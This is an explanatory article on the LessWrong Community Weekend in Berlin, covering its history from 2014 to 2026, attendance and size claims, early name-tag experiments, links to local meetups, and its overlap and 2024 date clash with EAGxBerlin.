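# The LessWrong Community Weekend in Berlin and its place in European rationalist and effective altruist networks

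## What the Berlin weekend is and why it is called Europe's largest rationalist gathering

The LessWrong Community Weekend (LWCW) is a four-day social gathering that volunteers organise in Berlin, now in late August or September. It began in April 2014 as a two-night meetup in a city hostel and has taken place every year since, though it was online in 2020 and 2021. Most attendees read LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence, or related blogs. The organisers have advertised the weekend at different times as the largest event of its kind in Europe and as the largest in the world.

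LessWrong's readers also meet in person in local groups. The people and groups that grew up around the forum are loosely called the rationalist community, and many of these people call themselves "aspiring rationalists". One of the best-known blogs connected to the community is Astral Codex Ten (ACX), Scott Alexander's successor to his blog Slate Star Codex. Twice a year he advertises his readers' local meetups together under the name Meetups Everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists planned meetups in more than 180 cities.

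Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that shares many people with the rationalists. Its members try to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. One local group's invitation, *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, describes this as looking for "high impact opportunities to tackle the world's most pressing problems". Some of the movement's own conferences are much bigger than the Berlin weekend.

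### The 2026 edition

For 2026 the organisers took over the whole youth hostel at Wannsee, a lake on the south-western outskirts of Berlin, from noon on Friday 11 September to noon on Monday 14 September. Applications opened on 4 April, and the team planned to send acceptances from 1 May. It asked applicants for 100 to 300 words on who they were, why they wanted to come and what they might contribute, and expected to accept roughly two in three. People with no earlier contact with the community were welcome to apply.

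A regular ticket cost €225 to €275, or about €75 to €92 a night, and covered three nights in a shared room, three vegan meals a day and a snack table open around the clock. Supporter tickets at €300, €400 or upwards of €500 helped pay for people who could not afford the regular price. The team matches roommates by sleep cycle, how lightly they sleep and preferred gender, and gives everyone a rapid covid test at the door.

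The programme follows the unconference model, in which participants propose and run most of the sessions. Until 2025 the organisers hung wall-sized paper planners on Friday afternoon, and attendees had filled them by Saturday morning. For 2026 the organisers switched to a digital schedule and promised at least 100 workshops, talks and activities. Past sessions have covered nuclear fusion as an energy source, the reliability of introspection, breathwork, and "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for the belief their disagreement depends on. The 2025 list included a question-and-answer session on AI safety, playfighting for adults and bedtime stories. Attendees do not have to run a session and can contribute in other ways, such as refilling the snack table.

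Most editions have also had a keynote speaker. In 2019, Wanja Wiese spoke on predictive theories of the mind and whether machines could be conscious. The 2025 weekend had two keynote speakers, the biologist Michael Levin (by video) and the writer and AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala. The organisers named no keynote speaker when they announced the 2026 weekend.

All these details of the 2026 edition are plans, so they show what the team offered but not how many people came in September or how the weekend went.

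Nobody makes money from the event, and its reliance on unpaid organisers has been a weak point. In February 2020 the team was already advertising in its *LessWrong Community Weekend 2020 Announcement* (2020) for somebody to run the following year's weekend, with a free ticket as the only reward. A few months later Linsefors (2020), in *Online LessWrong Community Weekend*, warned that the in-person weekend might not return the following year because the usual organisers were tired of doing so much unpaid work. She suggested donating €10 to €50 to LessWrong Deutschland, the registered association behind the weekend, with half going to past organisers and half to a bounty for future ones. A new team from Cologne and a few other places then took on the 2021 edition, with help from some of the earlier organisers.

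On-site helpers, whom the organisers call "angels", do much of the work in exchange for a cheaper ticket. According to *Less Wrong Community Weekend 2022* (2022), angels paid €75 that year while others paid €150, and the angels' work included building the reception desk and a "cuddle fort" and taking both apart on Monday.

### Attendance from 2014 to 2026

The weekend has clearly grown, though the figures for different years measure different things.

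| Year | People | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | slightly over 40 | sign-ups before the event |
| 2015 | 74 | count after the event |
| 2016 | 100 | planned capacity |
| 2017 | no figure | |
| 2018 | no figure | |
| 2019 | no figure | advertised as "the biggest one yet" |
| 2020 (online) | about 120 | expected, after applications closed |
| 2021 (online) | no figure | |
| 2022 | no figure | |
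| 2023 | 150 | advertised |
| 2024 | 250+ | advertised; full by 19 August |
| 2025 | 250+ | advertised |
| 2026 | 250+ | advertised |

Only the 2015 entry is a head count. Eighty people had signed up that year, and six (7.5 per cent) stayed away without telling anyone. The 2014 figure comes from an update that John and Tristan added to *European Community Weekend in Berlin* once they had to turn people away. Their conference room held about 40, so about that many people attended the first weekend.

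The event moved to Wannsee for 2016, and the ticket price rose to €150 with full board, from €70 with only breakfast in 2014. In *European Community Weekend 2016*, Nino, Christian and colleagues planned for 100 participants, up from 80 previously. At one point they had about 20 places left and were getting 5 to 15 sign-ups a month. The weekend may well have filled up, but the figure of 100 is planned rather than confirmed attendance.

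*European Community Weekend 2017* (Ackermann, 2017) and *European Community Weekend 2018 Announcement* (LessWrong Deutschland, 2018) give no participant numbers. The price stayed at €150 in both years. In 2019 the organisers added a day and raised the price to €200. LessWrong Deutschland (2019) called that edition the biggest so far, and it had ten places left with less than four weeks to go.

The 2020 weekend was planned as an ordinary one at Wannsee, from 11 to 14 September, with regular tickets at €175. After the pandemic began, it became a free three-day online event. Participants met on the chat platform Discord, filled in a shared calendar, and used video calls for the opening and closing sessions. Linsefors expected about 120 people, but that number is a poor measure of growth because online participants didn't need a bed or a ticket. The 2021 edition ran in much the same way, from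 10 to 12 September.

The organisers counted the online weekends of 2020 and 2021 as the seventh and eighth, but *Less Wrong Community Weekend 2022* has "our 7th year" again. Somebody may have reused the text from 2020, which has the same phrase, but seventh is also correct if one counts only the weekends held in Berlin. From 2023, which the organisers called the tenth, the count includes the online weekends, so the thirteenth weekend, in 2026, was the eleventh at which people could meet in person.

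When the event returned to Wannsee in 2022, the organisers said they usually had about 20 per cent more people wanting to attend than places. A year later they said the 2022 acceptance rate had been above 75 per cent, which is consistent with the earlier figure. They did not give the number of places in either statement.

The biggest jump, from 150 to "250+", came in 2024, when the organisers hired the entire hostel instead of sharing it with other guests as in earlier years. Every place was taken by 19 August 2024, almost four weeks before the start, so the 2024 figure is the most believable of the three. Even a full booking list slightly overstates attendance, though. If people had dropped out at the 2015 rate, 250 bookings would have meant about 231 attendees. The organisers printed "250+" again in 2025 and 2026, probably because of the hostel's capacity, so the repeated figure doesn't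 show whether attendance rose or fell.

The advertised number of sessions deserves similar caution. The organisers advertised "50+" sessions with four wall planners in 2019 and 2022, and "100+" with six planners in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they doubled the planners to twelve but still advertised "100+". These are round numbers written for an invitation, and nobody seems to have counted the sessions afterwards.

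### How the claim changed

In the weekend's first years, its organisers made no claim about its size. The founders described it in 2014 as the first European community meetup, and their successors wrote of rationalists coming from all over Europe. Even in 2019, the organisers compared the event only with its earlier editions.

The claim to be Europe's largest seems to have first appeared in February 2020, when the organisers announced that year's weekend as "Europe's largest annual Rationalist social gathering". That edition never took place in the form advertised. The announcements for the online weekends and for 2022 omit the phrase. It returned in 2023, without the word "annual", alongside the figure of 150.

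In 2024, with the whole hostel booked, the organisers called the weekend "the world's largest rationalist social gathering". They repeated this in their main announcement for 2025, but a shorter notice for the same weekend used "among the largest". By 2026 the main announcement used "one of the world's largest", and the listing on the events site Meetup used "one large rationalist social gathering".

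The organisers did not explain why they stopped calling the weekend the world's largest gathering and began calling it one of the world's largest. The advertised attendance had not fallen, so they had either learned of a bigger gathering elsewhere or become more careful about such claims. Their new wording also no longer implies that the weekend is Europe's largest, since one of the world's largest gatherings need not be the largest in Europe.

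### Testing the European claim

The organisers make this claim in texts meant to attract participants. They have no marketing budget, rely on word of mouth and ask readers to pass the invitation on. This promotional purpose doesn't suggest that the claim is false, but it is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

The claim to be Europe's largest depends heavily on the words "rationalist" and "social". Without them, the weekend is far from the largest event that its own public might attend. The largest recent EAGx conferences, which regional EA communities organise, have drawn about twice the number that the Berlin weekend advertises. Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reported 517 attendees and ranked the event second among recent EAGx conferences, behind that year's Berlin conference. EAGxBerlin (2025) had more than 500 registrations before it opened.

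Leaving out EA conferences is fair, because people go to them largely for careers, projects and professional contacts. When one of the LWCW organisers advertised the 2023 weekend on the EA Forum, he promised plenty of sessions on EA themes but asked readers to come for fun and to make friends, not for career advice. The two kinds of event are much easier to tell apart than the two communities, so the word "social" justifies the claim better than "rationalist" does.

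Meetups Everywhere is hard to compare for a different reason. It may well draw more people in total than any single weekend, but they attend separate meetups in more than 180 cities. The organiser of a Berlin ACX meetup in a city park expected 25 to 50 people.

The possible rivals among similar European events are small. A weekend for ACX and LessWrong readers in Munich in March 2026 drew about thirty people on the Friday evening and about forty on the Saturday, though these numbers are rough because they come from a half-fictional account pieced together from participants' stories. The EA Summer Camp comes closer. Its organisers planned the 2024 camp for 150 people, the same number the Berlin weekend advertised in 2023. It was also planned to run over several days by a lake near Berlin, with a programme made by the participants. The camp is aimed at people sympathetic to EA, so under a strict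 definition it is not a rationalist gathering. If it was also planned for 150 people in 2023, the Berlin weekend could be called "Europe's largest" that year only if the camp was excluded on those grounds.

The claim has been better supported since 2024. Even with 231 people instead of 250, the weekend would be one and a half times the size of the planned summer camp and more than five times the size of the Munich event. The ranking would change only if the advertised figure were badly wrong or a larger European gathering had gone unnoticed. The evidence is much weaker for 2020, when the organisers first made the claim, because the last in-person edition before then has no published attendance figure.

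An attendance figure would help settle whether the weekend is Europe's largest rationalist gathering. The organisers could probably supply one, since they assign every guest a bed and give each person who arrives a covid test, but their announcements for 2024, 2025 and 2026 don't mention the previous year's attendance. An outsider would also need comparable figures from other European gatherings, most of which are run by volunteers who have just as little reason to publish them.

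## Connecting local groups: the weekends of 2014 and 2015

The Berlin weekend began as a project of the city's LessWrong meetup, which was already holding evenings in restaurants a year earlier. In *Meetup : Berlin Meetup*, blob (2013) invited people to one of these evenings to go through a checklist of rationality habits, discuss their plans and make commitments. LessWrong readers elsewhere in Europe had similar small groups or none at all. When Alexander, Anne and colleagues announced the second weekend in *European Community Weekend 2015*, they still called the European community "pretty scattered".

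### The first weekend

In January 2014 John and Tristan invited readers who liked their local meetup and might enjoy a bigger one, as well as readers who had no meetup nearby. A commenter suggested adding "European" to the headline, and the organisers changed it.

The €70 ticket covered bed and breakfast and part of the rent for a conference room. The organisers planned a workshop on building habits, an introduction to meditation and a session on clicker training, which uses a click to mark behaviour that earns a reward. Anyone could also give a five-minute "lightning talk".

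The organisers had booked only 30 beds at first. Their *European Community Weekend 2014 retrospective* (2014) reports that sign-ups exceeded even their 90 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges they had thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true figure. They took 25 per cent more people than their planned maximum and still turned many away. They published neither the intervals nor the number of rejections, so cautious estimates, as well as high demand, may explain their surprise.

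A reply under the 2015 announcement, apparently from an organiser, put attendance at the first weekend at 47. That is a better figure than the earlier count of sign-ups, and it fits a limit raised from about 40 to 50.

Groups in other cities offered to host similar events, and the organisers thought the weekend might alternate between cities. It never left Berlin, and the organisers never explained why they dropped the idea. Before the first weekend took place, a commenter jokingly declared Berlin the official city of European LessWrong because of its "unbroken track records" as host. By the end of the 2015 weekend, people were talking about turning Berlin into a rationalist and EA hub. The weekend stayed there when its organisers changed in 2021.

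### Too many talks

In 2014 the organisers mainly wanted to build and strengthen connections between European readers, but the programme left little time for this. The audience asked so many questions that most speakers overran and took up much of the half-hour breaks. People did much of their socialising in the evenings, when they went to a park to play frisbee, climb trees and learn partner acrobatics.

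Several attendees complained about this balance. One never got a good chance to talk to some of the others, and suggested that nobody should lecture for more than 25 minutes without involving the audience. Another noticed that nearly everybody went to every workshop, so the few who skipped one had no company. Attendees agreed less about audience questions. One was annoyed by people who interrupted speakers with low-value questions and then argued with the answers. Another thought critical discussion was central to rationalism and wanted more time for it.

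The organisers accepted most of this. They decided to allow far more time for questions and to moderate the talks actively. For 2015 they chose a venue with several seminar rooms, so that sessions could run in parallel, and promised shorter talks and more social time. They also announced the second weekend about six months ahead. In 2014 they had given about two and a half months' notice, which one reader found too short for booking cheap flights.

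### The name tags

The best-documented experiment of the first weekend was a set of stickers for name tags. One sticker meant the wearer accepted hugs as a greeting, and another meant "no touching". Most attendees also wore a tag for "Crocker's rules", a convention of inviting blunt feedback and promising not to take offence.

The hug stickers were meant to spare attendees from guessing who would welcome a hug. Strangers usually keep their distance, so without a sticker, a person who would like a hug has to break that norm and risk imposing on somebody. One of the organisers explained that they had wanted to make room for both preferences and had expected a ratio of about 7 to 3 in favour of hugs, but got about 9 to 1. If those ratios covered all 47 attendees, about five people declined hugs, compared with the roughly fourteen the organisers had expected.

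Many attendees loved the result. One reported in the organisers' survey receiving "two orders of magnitude more hugs" than usual. Another, who normally needs a lot of personal space, almost never felt invaded and partly credited the tags.

The same lopsided ratio made the "no touching" stickers less effective. When nine people in ten welcome hugs, someone who doesn't look at the tag will usually guess right, so people stop looking. One attendee described getting ready to hug somebody before taking in what the symbol meant. The design made such mistakes easier because both stickers showed a red and a blue circle, overlapping on one and separate on the other. Some people also wore both stickers to say "ask first" or "hugs but nothing more", which blurred the meaning of each.

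An attendee who wore the "no touching" sticker in earnest had to interrupt several hugs. Another became distressed, and people who wanted to help hugged and patted them despite the sticker. These failures were more serious than an awkward greeting because the sticker was meant to protect these people. One person who welcomed hugs would have liked others to ask before a longer cuddle, but the stickers had no way to show that. The man who had misjudged this thought that relying on the stickers had made him pay less attention to body language. The two talked it over the next day, and both were glad they had.

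An organiser admitted overlooking a "no touching" sign despite having helped choose the symbols, and promised to make them easier to tell apart. The team had considered warning colours but had not wanted to make keeping one's distance look dangerous or negative. Attendees proposed a third sticker for "please ask first". Some had assumed that wearing no sticker already meant this, but others had not. A commenter pointed out that asking doesn't remove the awkwardness, since somebody may then have to say no.

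Both stickers were available again in 2015. One attendee thought he might have been the only person to wear the no-hugs sticker, so the imbalance probably persisted. Another found that with more people around, hugging everybody was no longer the default. Six survey respondents listed the tags among the things they liked, and seven wished the tags had been sturdier or that people had worn them more consistently.

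### The second weekend and its survey

The second weekend ran from 12 to 14 June 2015. It was already held at the Wannsee hostel and cost €150, including nearly all meals, so the move and the higher price date from 2015, not 2016. Its stated focus was "forming new and strengthening existing ties between our local communities". A reader from Vienna reported that many members of the meetup there had signed up.

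Afterwards the organisers reported 74 participants from 16 countries, but they listed only 15 countries of residence, twelve in Europe plus Israel, Singapore and the United States. They may have left one out or miscounted. The missing country could be Finland, since Finns had come in 2014, but this is a guess. The average age was 28.5. The organisers gave the gender split as 72.6 per cent male, 24.7 per cent female and 2.7 per cent other, which matches 53, 18 and 2 people out of 73.

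Forty of the 74 participants answered a follow-up survey.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How much they felt part of the community | completely integrated 17; integrated 13; ok 9; slightly excluded 1; excluded 0 |
| Whether they had known other participants beforehand | a lot of them (6–80) 23; just a handful 11; nobody or one person 6 |
| Amount of social activities | just right 30; a bit too little 8; a bit too much 2 |
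| Amount of content | just right 26; a bit too little 8; too little 2; a bit too much 4 |

Three-quarters of the respondents felt integrated or completely integrated. But 34 of the 40 already knew more than one other participant when they arrived, and 23 knew at least six. The organisers noted that many of the previous year's participants had signed up again.

The weekend could also create new friendships. Somebody who knew six people at the start could meet 67 others. Since only 47 people had attended in 2014, at least 27 of the 74 attendees were new to the weekend. Newcomers could fit in, too. Seventeen respondents had known a handful of people at most, but only ten respondents felt less than integrated. So at least seven of those seventeen felt integrated, and the number may have been much higher. The exact number is unknown because the organisers didn't publish how the two answers overlapped.

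They also didn't ask how many new people each participant had got to know. The survey therefore gives good evidence that the weekend maintained existing ties and that some people with few contacts felt welcome. The only evidence of new friendships and joint projects comes from attendees' comments. One said after the first weekend that he had made several interesting contacts and had been writing to them since.

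Depending on how the 34 people who didn't reply felt, the true share of participants who felt integrated could be anywhere from 41 per cent (30 out of 74) to 86 per cent. It is probably nearer the upper figure, given how warm the public comments were, but people who feel left out are also less likely to fill in an organiser's form or post a thank-you note. The organisers published the results three weeks after the event and don't seem to have surveyed the same people again, so nobody knows how many of the new contacts lasted until the following summer.

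### How people got to know each other

In 2015 the organisers set aside five hours for lightning talks, partly to help people start conversations. Topics ranged from loving-kindness meditation to how to give good feedback. Speakers could show strangers what they cared about in five minutes, and the format suited shy newcomers better than a long lecture would have. When the organisers asked what people had liked, thirteen respondents mentioned the talks, and the same number mentioned the other participants.

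A professional facilitator also led "relating games", guided exercises meant to build trust between people who don't know each other. Eight respondents praised them, though an attendee well over twice the median age stayed away for fear of seeming out of place. The rest of the time was free for attendees to start their own activities, and they soon filled the schedule with workouts, swimming, massages, stargazing and the building of a large blanket fort. This freedom had drawbacks, as seven respondents found it hard to tell what was happening when and where, and three wanted more activities for small groups or pairs.

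Some participants had known each other online long before they met in person at the weekends. They used the LessWrong Study Hall, a virtual room open around the clock where people worked alongside each other and chatted in between. LessWrong Wiki's *Study Hall* described it as busiest in the European afternoon and evening, so its regulars were natural guests for a European weekend. The organisers credited the regulars' cheerfulness with much of the friendly mood in 2014, and a handful came in 2015.

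Many guests stayed on in Berlin for the week after the 2015 event. Locals offered enough beds and couches that nobody had to book a room, and hosts and guests went bouldering, practised acrobatics in a park and held a rooftop party. The organisers thought it felt almost like a second event. A week in somebody's home is more likely to start a friendship than a conversation between two talks. Nino and colleagues promised to coordinate the couches themselves for 2016. The organisers also arranged follow-up hangouts after both weekends, and emphasised one-to-one conversations the second time.

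### What happened in Hamburg

Hamburg is the clearest example of a weekend affecting a local group. The group had started shortly before the April 2014 weekend in Berlin. *LessWrong Hamburg First Meetup Notes* describes a first evening of books and board games early that year. Before leaving for Berlin, Zarncke (2014) announced in *Meetup : LessWrong Hamburg* a meetup at which he would report on the event. According to *Meetup Notes*, the participants also tried a session on memory techniques inspired by a Berlin workshop. Two visitors from the Bielefeld and Paderborn meetup slept at Zarncke's home afterwards, and the two groups planned a joint meeting on Skype. It is unclear whether they had found each other through the Berlin weekend.

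The Hamburg group later fell quiet. The 2015 weekend closed with a talk on "sustainable change" that prompted participants to act on what they had learned, and the Hamburg organiser committed to holding another meetup. He planned it with help from blob, who had announced the Berlin evening in 2013. Within five weeks, on 17 July 2015, 24 people met in a room his employer had lent him, and he ended the evening with a short version of the "sustainable change" talk. In *LessWrong Hamburg Meetup July 2015 Summary* (2015), he credited the Berlin weekend with motivating him.

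The Berlin weekend was only partly responsible for this revival. Zarncke had already restarted the Hamburg group on a small scale in March, almost three months earlier, mostly with his own friends and a guest from Bremen (Zarncke, 2015, *Meetup : LessWrong-like Meetup Hamburg*). He found a larger audience in July by inviting colleagues and advertising on the Meetup site. According to an update in *Meetup : LessWrong Hamburg* (2015), most of those expected had no LessWrong background. The weekend gave him the energy and some of the material for this much bigger meeting, but he found most of the people elsewhere.

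The revival lasted at least until he announced another large meetup for October, in *Meetup : LessWrong Hamburg 2015 Q4* (2015). By autumn 2023, Hamburg's ACX meetup had a different contact, who was "just looking to get in touch with other interested people". That sounds more like someone starting a group than running an established one in its ninth year.

Hamburg's group seems to be the only one documented as having revived after one of the weekends, and no group clearly started because of one. Bremen's ACX group formed another way, when people who met there at a Meetups Everywhere event in spring 2023 decided to keep meeting every month. By the autumn it had grown from two members to four.

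### Links to local groups up to 2026

The organisers continued to advertise the weekend through local groups, including some far from Berlin. Ackermann sent the 2017 announcement to a mailing list in Seattle, and in 2020 the organisers used their LessWrong Community Weekend account to write to a Moscow list for practical rationality. The web archive shows three views of the first message and 19 of the second, though subscribers could also have read them by email. Nobody recorded whether anyone travelled from either city as a result.

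There is little sign of a formal structure behind such contacts. LessWrong Deutschland's announcements don't describe local meetups as branches or members of the association. People apply to the weekend as individuals, and groups have no reserved places. The links depend on particular people who run a meetup, attend the weekend and sometimes help in another city. One later Berlin organiser had previously run a meetup in Hamburg, and he remembered the monthly Berlin meetup as one man's responsibility. This arrangement needs almost no upkeep, but a link can disappear when one person moves away or loses interest.

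The growth of ACX meetups has given the weekend many more local groups that it could connect. *Meetups Everywhere 2023* (2023) lists 56 meetups in 24 European countries for that autumn, including ten in Germany. Many were tiny. The Stockholm organiser thought a party of more than about seven might need a bigger place, and the one in Nice knew of nobody who was interested. A shared announcement on a popular blog links these meetups, and their network would exist without the Berlin weekend. Organisers of ACX and rationality meetups in Europe, the Middle East and Africa have also had their own retreat, which Sam F. Brown announced on LessWrong in September 2022 for the following year.

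In Berlin the two networks overlap almost completely. The Berlin Rationalist Community's Meetup page lists informal evenings with soup, a reading group for LessWrong's founding essays, EA meetups and the community weekend as parts of one programme. In 2026 the group advertised the spring ACX meetup and that year's weekend together. Parts of the page are old, since it still lists the weekend as a three-day event.

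Milli | Martin tried to attract the weekend's visitors to an ACX meetup in Humboldthain, a Berlin park, pointing out that the date fell between EAGxBerlin and the LessWrong Community Weekend and hoping that people would be "still / already in Berlin". The invitation doesn't include a year, but the same text appeared on the EA Forum as *Astral Codex Ten Meetup Fall 2023* (2023), and the blog's list for that autumn includes the same host in the same park on Saturday 16 September. The community weekend began the following Friday, 22 September.

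Afterwards the host wrote that the turnout had amazed him, without giving a number, and offered to put anyone interested in touch with Berlin's rationalist or EA groups. A visitor who had come for either of the larger events could find a local group by sending him one message. The timing was particular to that year; in 2025 he held the autumn meetup on 11 October, long after the weekend's guests had gone home.

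## Overlap with effective altruism: the date clash of 2024

In 2023 the community weekend began twelve days after EAGxBerlin ended, so a visitor could attend both, with an ACX meetup in between. In 2024 both events began on the afternoon of Friday 13 September. The conference ran until Sunday evening at Urania, a venue in central Berlin, and the community weekend ran until Monday at the hostel in Wannsee.

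In *LessWrong Community Weekend 2024 [applications closed]* (2024), the weekend's organisers attributed the clash to "limited availability of conference centres". They did not say which event had struggled to find a venue, but it was probably EAGxBerlin, since the weekend has used the same youth hostel for years. Readers knew about the clash more than four months ahead, since one commenter suggested going instead to an EAGx conference in the Nordic countries that began on 26 April.

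The same commenter had been to both kinds of event and thought it would be "a really bad idea" to attend both at once, because both were intense and "100 percent of EAGx overlaps with LWCW". Every hour of the conference fell within the weekend, but the percentage does not measure how many people belong to both communities. The commenter leaned towards the weekend, which happens once a year, while EAGx had other European editions, including one in Utrecht in July.

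### The accommodation ticket

The organisers called the date clash "an unkind choice having to pick one community over the other". They didn't explain why, but they were describing a choice between groups of people more than between programmes. A missed talk is fairly easy to make up for, but the few days a year when friends from several countries are in the same building are harder to replace. Someone active in both communities would have lost those days with one of them.

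Because the dates clashed, the weekend's organisers offered a cheaper ticket to people who wanted to sleep at the hostel and spend their days at EAGxBerlin. These people first had to apply to the weekend. The organisers opened applications in May and expected to process most of them by the end of June. Those who got a place bought a regular ticket for €250, then applied to EAGxBerlin in July in the usual way. If the conference accepted them too, they could email the weekend's organisers for a €100 refund, which reduced the price to the accommodation-only rate of €150.

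Guests paid €150 for a place in a four-person room for three nights, with breakfast. The price list on the same page listed this ticket at €100, and the organisers don't seem to have corrected either figure, so the refund was €100 or €150, depending on which price they applied.

Paying in full for the weekend first protected people who weren't sure of getting into the conference. If they had waited for its decision, they could have ended up with a place at neither event. Canzler and Gruban (2024) announced the conference on 12 July in *Applications are open for EAGxBerlin, 13-15 September 2024*. Four days later, the weekend's organisers wrote in *Fully booked—LessWrong Community weekend* (2024) that they had 50 of their 250 places left. Those had gone by 19 August, but the conference's application deadline was 28 August, and its team later extended it to 4 September.

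The organisers were less clear about how much of the weekend these guests could join. They promised them the "unique LWCW atmosphere and community" and the freedom to decide which sessions to attend and where, but justified the low price by saying that such guests wouldn't "really participate in LWCW". The evenings were the obvious time to join in, as sessions often ran well into the night. Canzler and Gruban advertised the combination as "Career development by day, rationalist discussions by night - it's possible." Anyone who followed this plan closely would have missed the opening ceremony at four on Friday and the closing ceremony on Sunday afternoon.

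When a reader asked about sleeping elsewhere, an organiser replied that guests were free to do so but would still pay the full price.

### What the clash shows about shared attendance

Both teams clearly expected some people to be interested in both events. The weekend's organisers created a ticket for them, and the conference's organisers encouraged them to apply for both. But neither team published how many people applied for both or how many bought the ticket.

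Both events drew plenty of people despite the clash. The weekend filled its 250 places, and *EA Germany's 2024 report, 2025 strategy and funding* (Tegeler and Gruban, 2024) reported about 500 participants at the conference. These figures are only weak evidence that few people were torn between the two. The weekend had a waiting list, so somebody else could take the place of anyone who chose the conference. Some of the 250 may also have been accommodation-only guests who spent their days at Urania. About 200 places had gone by 16 July, when people had only just begun applying to the conference, so many of the weekend's guests committed before they knew whether they could attend EAGxBerlin.

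The conference's attendance is also hard to interpret. In 2022 a local organiser expected 700 to 1,000 people at EAGxBerlin, far more than came in 2024, but that was a forecast, and the clash is only one possible reason for a decline. When the 2025 conference passed 500 registrations, its team expected it to become the biggest Berlin edition "in recent years". The 2023 edition, which did not clash with the weekend, was therefore probably not much bigger than the 2024 one. Any loss of participants to the clash was too small to see in such rough figures. Asking about the other event on either registration form would have given much better evidence.

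### A conference and a holiday

The two teams planned very different weekends.

| | EAGxBerlin 2024 | Berlin weekend 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised purpose | career steps, professional contacts, work on major problems | intellectual exploration, socialising, fun |
| Programme | mostly planned by a content lead | mostly run by attendees, who prepare most sessions beforehand |
| Price | suggested donation of €120, with an option to pay nothing | €250 |
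| Bed | not included | included |
| Minimum age | 18 | none |
| Organisers | EA Germany, which has paid staff | unpaid volunteers |

According to *EAGxBerlin 2024*, Saturday was the "day of action". Fifteen organisations offered jobs and volunteer roles at a fair, and participants had two hours to question career advisers. On Sunday two charities ran a drive for pledges to donate. Topics of the talks and workshops included biosecurity, global health, climate change, AI safety and animal welfare. Entertainment included a musical about an AI that becomes conscious.

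The weekend's organisers had arranged a keynote by the cognitive scientist Anna Riedl, who studies how people can reason well under radical uncertainty. Attendees supplied most of the other sessions, which in earlier years had included ecstatic dancing and workshops on polyamory. Those would have fit poorly with the conference's code of conduct, which describes EAGx as "a professional learning and networking event" and prohibits using the event app or scheduled meetings for romantic purposes.

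The finances are just as different. *EAGxBerlin 2025* puts the cost of an EAGx conference at €500 to €1,000 per person, without accommodation. If the 2024 conference cost about the same, a standard donation of €120 covered at most a quarter of it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's largest conferences, helps to fund the regional ones. The weekend charged €250 for three nights, all meals and the programme. It could charge this little partly because guests shared rooms and the organisers were unpaid.

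### The EA Summer Camp

The EA Summer Camp, organised by Laszlo, Nina and Marlyn (2024), began five days after the conference did and ran from Wednesday 18 to Sunday 22 September at a campsite on the river Havel in Berlin. They had planned for 150 people but later wrote in their invitation that they expected "over a hundred". The weekend's organisers mentioned the camp to guests who were thinking of staying on, because it would bring "a lot of awesome people" to the city. Guests who left the hostel on Monday had two nights before the camp opened.

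The camp resembled the Berlin weekend much more than EAGxBerlin. In earlier years its participants had offered ecstatic dance, breathwork, rationality techniques and "authentic relating" (exercises in open conversation), all of which have also featured at the weekend. Laszlo and colleagues warned that the camp was a bad place to get work done, and directed anyone with career plans to EAGxBerlin the week before. A year later, *EA Summer Camp 2025* (2025) described the camp as the "polar opposite of EAG conferences".

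So effective altruists keep their own professional and social events apart, which makes the choice in September 2024 look a little less like one between two communities. An effective altruist who went to Wannsee instead of Urania may have wanted a social event more than a professional one, and could still see EA friends at the camp a few days later.

### People who moved between the communities

The organiser who advertised the 2023 weekend on the EA Forum gave the fullest personal account of the overlap. He said the event wasn't explicitly about EA but had a lot in common with it. At the 2018 weekend he had made his first EA friends in person and found a sense of community. He then began to take EA ideas seriously and eventually changed his career to focus far more on doing good. He said LessWrong online had never affected him in this way.

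The story is plausible and specific, but it is one man's account of his own life in a text written to attract attendees. He had already discovered LessWrong, so he might have found EA another way. He also didn't say what his new work was. People who went in 2018, met some effective altruists and carried on as before had no reason to write about it.

In 2024 the organisers made a broader claim, telling newcomers that the weekend was how "many people meet great friends in the LW and EA communities", but they gave no numbers. In their comments from that year, other attendees praised the people and the atmosphere but didn't describe a change of career.

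Tegeler and Gruban quoted feedback from a software developer who had planned to stay in that field but said EAGxBerlin had persuaded them to try technical AI safety research, starting straight after the event. The developer gave this feedback while the enthusiasm was fresh, and the organisers did not report whether the intention lasted. Nobody seems to have published a similar account of the Community Weekend, although its past sessions have included AI safety and "value drift in EA", the worry that people's commitment to altruism fades with time.

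The sources also lack accounts from people who tried both communities and found them unlike each other. Such accounts are unlikely to appear in invitations and the replies beneath them, which mostly attract people who want to come back. The 2023 invitation does distinguish between the communities, listing EA with transhumanism and ACX among the "adjacent" communities whose members its author hoped would apply.

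### Shared contacts in Berlin

The two local groups also advertise each other. The Berlin Rationalist Community's page lists fortnightly EA meetups with lightning talks and recommends them as a way to get involved in EA projects. That entry may be outdated, like other parts of the page, because EA Berlin's own visitor guide lists monthly events instead. The guide refers visitors interested in LessWrong or Slate Star Codex to the rationalists' Meetup group.

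The two communities also have an organiser in common, Milli, who hosted the ACX meetup in Humboldthain and was one of the two contacts for EA Berlin. He had become involved in EA at the 2022 conference and described himself as very passionate about rationality. A newcomer who wrote to him about one community could easily hear about the other.

The groups still keep separate programmes. EA Berlin's organisers acknowledged that some members were interested in meditation, festivals and non-traditional relationships, but restricted official events to EA topics so that everybody would feel welcome. Many people at the community weekend shared those interests.

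### Money from effective altruist funders

The Berlin weekend has no known grant from EA Funds, the movement's main group of grant-making funds. A small grant would be easy to miss, though, among the 1,591 entries for 2017 to 2025 in EA Funds' *Grants Database*.

One of these funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund, has supported rationality meetups elsewhere. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for rationality meetups in New York City* records a $1,000 grant to Overcoming Bias NYC in April 2023. The grant's stated aim was to increase "exposure to and engagement with effective altruism", so the fund was supporting the meetups at least partly to bring people into EA.

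Such grants may be rare mainly because few groups ask for them. EA Funds' *May-August 2021* (2021) lists 42 grants totaling about $1.7 million. When a reader pointed out that no LessWrong or ACX group was among the recipients, one of the fund's managers replied that hardly any had applied. The manager recalled that the fund had since received more than 25 applications from EA groups and fewer than three from rationality groups.

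### The dates since 2024

The two events have not clashed again.

| Year | Berlin weekend | EAGxBerlin | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22–25 September | 8–10 September | 12 |
| 2024 | 13–16 September | 13–15 September | none |
| 2025 | 29 August–1 September | 3–5 October | 32 |
| 2026 | 11–14 September | 13–15 November | 60 |

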